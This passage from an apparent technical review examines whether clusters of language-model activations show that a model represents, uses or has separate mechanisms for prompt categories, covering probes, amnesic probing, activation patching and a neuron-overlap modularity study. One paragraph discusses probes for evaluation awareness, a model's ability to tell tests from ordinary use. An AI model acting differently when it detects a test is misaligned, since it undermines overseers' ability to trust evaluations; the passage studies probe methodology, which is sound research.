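The studies disagree partly because they use different statistics. Linear classifiers can ignore irrelevant directions, unlike hit rates and dense regions. If the later layers add large differences related to the next token, neighbours may stop sharing a topic even though a classifier can still identify it. For example, in Doimo and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B with five examples in the prompt, the model's linear output layer picked the correct answer letter 65% of the time from the last token's final vector, but the dense regions in the late layers hardly matched the letters.

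The choice of token matters too. Saglam and colleagues used the last token, which in an abstract is usually a full stop, so some of the early rise must come from attention bringing in information from the rest of the text. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so this effect can't explain the rise in their scores.

Differences in baselines explain less. A word-count baseline has the same value at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. An untrained network can have a different score at each layer, so comparing with it could change the curve's shape. In the table, only Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report such a comparison for a language model.

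Even studies that use similar statistics sometimes disagree. In Bouwens's study, linear probes became less accurate in the late layers of Mistral-7B, while the classifiers of Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues improved with depth in a model of the same name. Bouwens used 215 task prompts and an instruction-tuned model, whereas Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used thousands of ordinary texts. Scaling strongly affected the rankings in Bouwens's study, so the late drop in accuracy needs to be confirmed with more prompts before researchers try to explain it.

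Another possibility is that groups last into the final layers when the category helps determine the output. The match was strong in late layers both for the synthetic tasks, which determined the next symbol, and for the answer letter, which was itself the output. An MMLU question's subject does not indicate whether the answer is A or B, and the match with subjects was strongest in early layers. No study in the table varied whether the category helped determine the output while keeping the prompts' content constant. An experimenter could do this by giving a model the same MMLU questions twice, asking once for the answer letter and once for the name of the subject, with the same final tokens both times. If this explanation is right, the late layers should group the questions by subject only when the model is asked to name the subject.

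## What a cluster shows about how the model works

Researchers who find a hit rate above chance often go on to draw conclusions about the model itself. Written out, the usual inference consists of five claims:

1. A prompt's nearest neighbours share its category more often than chance predicts.
2. The activations carry information about the category.
3. That information goes beyond the wording of the prompts.
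4. The model uses it to produce its output.
5. The model has a separate mechanism for each category, or silently does work that only that category requires.

The hit rate is direct evidence only for the first claim. Each later claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true, so each needs its own evidence.

### What the activations carry information about

Activations carry information about the category if they help to predict the category of a new prompt. A high hit rate doesn't guarantee this, because it may come entirely from shared templates. In that case, the nearest neighbour of a prompt from a new template could be in any category. Testing on templates that the original experiment didn't use addresses this problem.

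Even then, the claim is limited because the model computes its activations from the prompt. They can't contain more information about the category than the text does, and the experimenter usually assigned the labels by reading that text. Activations that preserve most of the text will carry information about almost any label a reader could assign, such as whether a prompt mentions a fruit, even if the model doesn't need that information.

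The activations may also reflect something that merely accompanies the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found an example in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Other researchers had trained linear probes to separate benchmark questions from user requests and treated the probes' accuracy as evidence of this ability. Devbunova trained such a probe on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 prompts of each kind with matched lengths. Two further sets broke the link between context and format: user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a test of dialogue understanding. These are the shares of prompts that the probes classified as tests at layer 24:

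| Prompts | Probe trained on the first two sets | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The probe trained on two sets had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark question. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe still classified almost all of them as ordinary use.

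Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four sets had learned the context itself (test or ordinary use). But every prompt labelled as ordinary use came from one collection of user requests, ShareGPT, and every test prompt came from elsewhere, so the probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although they are test prompts. Training the probe on some data sets and evaluating it on entirely different ones, for both labels, would show whether it recognises tests in general.

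### Information beyond the wording

The text already contains everything the activations could reveal about the category, so "beyond the wording" means that the activations group prompts by category where simple features of the text, such as word counts, length and format, do not. The sycophancy probe for Gemma, described earlier, barely met this requirement.

One way to support the claim is to keep the text constant and change only the instruction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, did this with three language models and three models that also process images. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received the same 1,920 short stories twice, once with a question about their topic and once with a question about their emotion. Across models and data sets, the activations at the final token matched a task's labels better when the prompt included the question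 for that task. The stories' wording can't explain the difference, because it didn't change. However, the difference could still come from the expected answer, because stories that call for the same answer, such as "joy", may move closer together at the final token.

If the instruction has to stay the same, the experimenter can add control items that match the wording but not the label. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses such items with questions about cause and effect, to rule out surface wording as an explanation for what the hidden states contain. The paper also reports that hidden states can encode the correct causal direction when the model's yes-or-no answer is wrong, particularly for questions whose answers contradict common sense. So information that goes beyond the wording doesn't always determine the output.

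### Presence and use

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing the activations. One way is to remove the information and check whether the output gets worse, which tests whether the information is necessary. Another is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes to match the first run. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

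Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to show that a property can be easy to decode without being important for the model's task. They studied BERT in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from every activation.
3. Repeat both steps until no new classifier does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.
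4. Pass the altered activations to the output layer and measure how often BERT still predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
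| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing information about them slightly improved word prediction. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's output layer appears to depend on that information. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry vectors destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are.

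The finding about phrase boundaries is also narrow, because the 94% accuracy comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, accuracy was about 58%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.4. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A removal test can show that one part of a model doesn't need some information in one setting, but the rest of the model may still use it.

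*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, a task for which the researchers knew the relevant variables in advance. The networks had two layers and one attention head per layer. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers could decode how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

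This doesn't quite show that the network ignores nesting depth, because Sharma and colleagues decoded depth after the second layer, when attention had already found the matching bracket. If they also removed the depth information there, they could only have shown that the network no longer needed it. Their other tests, which changed the inputs to attention, suggest that depth information does help direct attention to the right bracket.

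A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on activations from trials in which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one condition, the probe identified the correct answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the information as present but not used. The correct answer may instead have influenced the output, but less than a competing candidate did. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the information and checking whether the correct answer's score falls.

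A decodable direction sometimes affects the output in the opposite way from what researchers expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigated why a small language model performed below chance on a forced-choice test at one stage of training. One possible cause was a direction that distinguished repeated names from new ones. Removing that direction should have raised accuracy if it had caused the errors, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when the researchers subtracted it once and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much.

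The evidence that a model uses information in its activations is stronger when altering an activation changes the output as predicted. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols that depended on a hidden, changing state. The best estimate of that state could be decoded from the activations, and patching the decoded part steered the models' predictions. Statistics about pairs of adjacent symbols could also be decoded accurately, but the causal tests suggested that the models did not rely on them when the sequence required tracking the hidden state.

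### Task identity and transferable representations

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain information about the task in the prompt, and whether the model uses that information. They used 14 simple tasks that resemble prompt categories, including giving antonyms, translating English words into French, and naming capitals. A typical prompt contained several solved examples, each with a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:", followed by a new question. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on Qwen3 models.

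Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the activation at a single token, which tests whether the activation contains information about the task. They tested whether the model uses that information by copying an activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. The prompt "Q: queens A:" doesn't indicate that the word should be translated into French. If the model writes "reines" after the researchers insert an activation from a French translation prompt, that activation is sufficient to induce the task. They call such an activation a transferable task representation.

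The two tests gave very different results:

- **Task identity:** After the first complete example, classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly at all the formatting tokens ("Q", "A", both colons and the line break). These tokens are the same in every task, so the tokens themselves can't give the task away. Accuracy also remained high among nine list tasks with shared vocabulary.
- **Transferable representations:** These appeared mainly at the colon just before the answer. Activations from the other formatting tokens induced almost no correct answers for most tasks when inserted at the same token in the new prompt.

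An experimenter could therefore find clear task clusters at tokens whose activations can't make the model perform the task on their own. Averaging over tokens would mix many such activations with the few that can.

The division is only partial. When the researchers inserted activations from the colon after "Q" at the final colon, this partly restored some tasks. Classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens also identified the task at the final colon, with perfect accuracy for most tasks and 75% to 81% for tasks that involved rearranging lists or selecting items from them. The information that identifies a task therefore partly overlaps with the information that induces it.

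On two counting tasks, even inserting the activation from the final colon after 32 examples gave less than half the accuracy that the models achieved with the examples present. For prompts that combined several tasks, such as giving an antonym and then naming a product's maker, the activation usually induced only the first task. Inserting activations from the comma before a later answer produced that answer 20% to 46% of the time, but inserting activations from the colon at that comma almost never did.

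Li and colleagues call the persistent task identity inert, but their experiments support a weaker conclusion because they mostly changed one token's activation at one layer. Later tokens can attend to many earlier ones, so several activations may contribute together even if none is sufficient alone. To test whether the model needs task identity, one could remove it from all the earlier tokens of a prompt with examples and measure whether the final answer gets worse.

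### A causal test for prompt categories

The same method works with centroids. The experimenter subtracts the translation centroid from the spelling centroid, adds the difference to the activation of "Translate 'bread' into French", and checks whether the model begins to spell the word. Adding a random vector of the same length controls for the general effect of disturbing the activation. Adding the difference between two unrelated centroids, such as geography and grammar, tests whether the effect is specific to spelling. If the model spells new words in new templates only when the spelling difference is added, that difference contains information the model can use.

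The test has to use activations that can still affect the output. After the final layer of a language model, activations at earlier positions may still cluster perfectly, but changing them no longer affects the next token. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy from activations at the parts of the image that contained shapes, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer.

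The distance between two activations also doesn't reliably predict how different the outputs will be. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced one prompt's last-token activation with another's after the first layer. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant at first, changed sharply over a short stretch, and then levelled off. In networks with random weights, it changed smoothly. Two activations can therefore be close together but on opposite sides of a sharp boundary. Janiak and colleagues suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region, where the output barely changes, but their evidence is only a few pairs of prompts that differ in their last word.

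### One mechanism can produce many clusters

Even if a model uses category information, it may handle every category with the same mechanism. A bracket network, for example, has to predict a different closing bracket for each of 20 or more bracket types, so its final activations must differ by type. But one attention head finds the matching open bracket for all of them, and only the information passing through that head differs.

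Testing whether a model silently does task-specific work requires a different method. Suppose a prompt asks a model to copy the sentence "What is 17 + 5?" and its activation falls among those of the arithmetic prompts. The model may have added the numbers, or the activation may only reflect that the sentence is about arithmetic. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter could vary the numbers, train a probe to predict the sum, and test it on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. The probe must do better than one trained on the input embeddings, because a sum is easy to estimate from the numbers. As a causal test, the experimenter could then replace the activation with one for a different sum and check whether the model's answer to a later question about the result changes.

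### A study of separate mechanisms

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on separate mechanisms. It tests whether related tasks depend on the same neurons, meaning units inside the MLPs, in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each of these four domains corresponds to a network in the human brain, although researchers have not checked many of the individual tasks against brain recordings.

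Han and colleagues compared neurons that they had selected by estimated causal effect, rather than raw activations. They wrote pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and kept only pairs that the model answered correctly. For each neuron, they then computed

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much a small increase in the neuron's activation would raise the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. A neuron therefore scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and that difference favours the correct answer. For each task, the researchers summed each neuron's scores over all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

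They measured overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, the groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. They repeated the grouping using only the similarity of the prompts' text:

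| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.36 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 |
| Input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap was also higher within domains in a regression that accounted for each measure of text similarity separately. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations after accounting for sentence-embedding similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. General similarity in meaning therefore accounts for more of the pattern than shared vocabulary does, but not for all of it.

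The scores only estimate causal effect, so Han and colleagues changed the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

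| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

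This is much better evidence of specialisation than a cluster of activations, because changing the neurons changes the model's behaviour, mostly on related tasks. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the overall average. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average drop from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

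### What remains disputable about the modularity study

The results fit partial specialisation better than fully separate mechanisms. If two tasks have equally large sets of neurons, the 12.9% overlap within a domain means that they share only about 23% of them. The 3.0% overlap between domains means that they share about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random sets. The gap between these overlaps also narrows as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets necessarily overlap more, but random sets of that size would overlap by only about 2.6%, so many moderately important neurons contribute to several domains.

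The large accuracy drops also depend partly on how the researchers changed the neurons. Inserting values from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead replaced the activations in Qwen2.5-32B with their average or with zero, accuracy within a domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. Accuracy in other domains fell even less, so the neurons still mattered most in their own domain, but the model kept most of its accuracy without them.

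Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control because it can do most of the language tasks but fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05) without the language tasks. They conclude that the full pattern appears only in models that can perform the tasks. On their standardised measure, the effect in GPT-2 was 0.37, about half the lowest value in the large models (0.68), although they describe it as an order of magnitude weaker.

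GPT-2 is also a weak control for ability, because it differs from the other models in size and training. On the reasoning tasks, it usually ranked the same answer highest for both versions of a prompt, so there was little relevant contrast to measure. Comparing earlier and later training stages of one large model would separate ability from model size, and testing an untrained copy would show how much the architecture and prompts contribute.

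The form of the answer could also explain the clustering. The researchers calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, where arithmetic tasks usually require a number and physical tasks a word such as "floats" or "sinks". Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples, and three social tasks use a similar format. A neuron that responds only to the template scores zero, because the template is the same in both versions of a prompt. But a neuron that helps turn a difference between scenarios into one of two labels could score highly in all these tasks. The text baselines don't control for this. A direct check would be to compare how many neurons the three social tasks with solved examples share with the physical tasks and with the other six social tasks.

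Han and colleagues' study doesn't establish what clusters of raw activations mean. It discards neurons that respond to a category without affecting the answer, and those neurons may contribute heavily to cosine similarities and hit rates. The study doesn't report a comparison of hit rates with neuron overlap for the same 46 tasks, which would show whether ordinary clustering predicts which tasks share neurons.

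### When the hit rate is at chance

Conversely, a chance-level hit rate doesn't show that the model fails to represent the category. The signal may occupy only a few dimensions, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong token. In the study by Li and colleagues, testing only the "A" token would have missed most of the transferable representations, which were present at the next token.

A network can also use information that probes decode poorly. In the middle layers of the counting network, Huang and Chang's probes recovered the total count from the shapes' activations only poorly. But when they patched a shape's activation from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one, the network answered "two". With three or four shapes, patching moved the answer in the right direction but often failed to restore the full count.

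A model may be able to use information that a probe can't find. Elazar and colleagues' argument that the model can't use the information if a probe performs at chance therefore holds only if the probe could have found it. Suppose two coordinates are each either 1 or −1, and a prompt is arithmetic if they have the same sign and translation if they don't. Both categories have the same average, so a linear probe fitted by least squares performs at chance. The nearest-neighbour hit rate can detect this pattern because the prompts form four tight groups, but enough noise in other coordinates reduces it to chance too. A later MLP could still compare the two signs and use the result.

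A model's behaviour can change without changing the hit rate. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps from the activations under one question to those under another, then inserted the mapped activations while the model processed the first question. The simplest map, which added the same vector to every activation, made the answers more similar to those for the second question. Adding the same vector leaves all distances between the texts' activations unchanged, so their nearest neighbours stay the same. Maps that could also mix coordinates changed the behaviour further and nearly reproduced the grouping by label.

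A null result is more informative if the experimenter measures what the test could have detected. The experimenter can shuffle the labels, add an artificial offset to the activations of each shuffled category, and increase the offset's length until the hit rate reliably exceeds chance. If offsets of length 2 are detectable, a chance-level result is evidence against a real offset of that size at that layer and position. It provides little evidence about smaller offsets, other kinds of pattern or other tokens.

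### Clustering as a first screen

Despite these limits, clustering is a reasonable first screen. It needs only one run per prompt and no training, so an experimenter can compare every layer and several token positions in minutes. Causal tests take much more work. Han and colleagues needed carefully matched prompts for 46 tasks and tested 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks in their ablation experiments. The screen can help the experimenter decide where to begin, and unexpected neighbours can reveal a shared template or a badly chosen category before the causal tests start.

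The screen works best if a positive result leads to a causal test and a negative one doesn't end the investigation. A false positive, such as the decodable phrase boundaries in BERT, leads to one unnecessary experiment, whereas a false negative can lead researchers to miss the discovery. Someone who tested only the most decodable activations in Huang and Chang's network would have examined the shapes in the final layers, where patching had no effect, and skipped the middle layers, where it changed the answer. Including a few layers and positions with low hit rates in the causal tests reduces this risk. It also tests the screen, which is useful only if interventions at the places it selects affect the output more often than interventions elsewhere.
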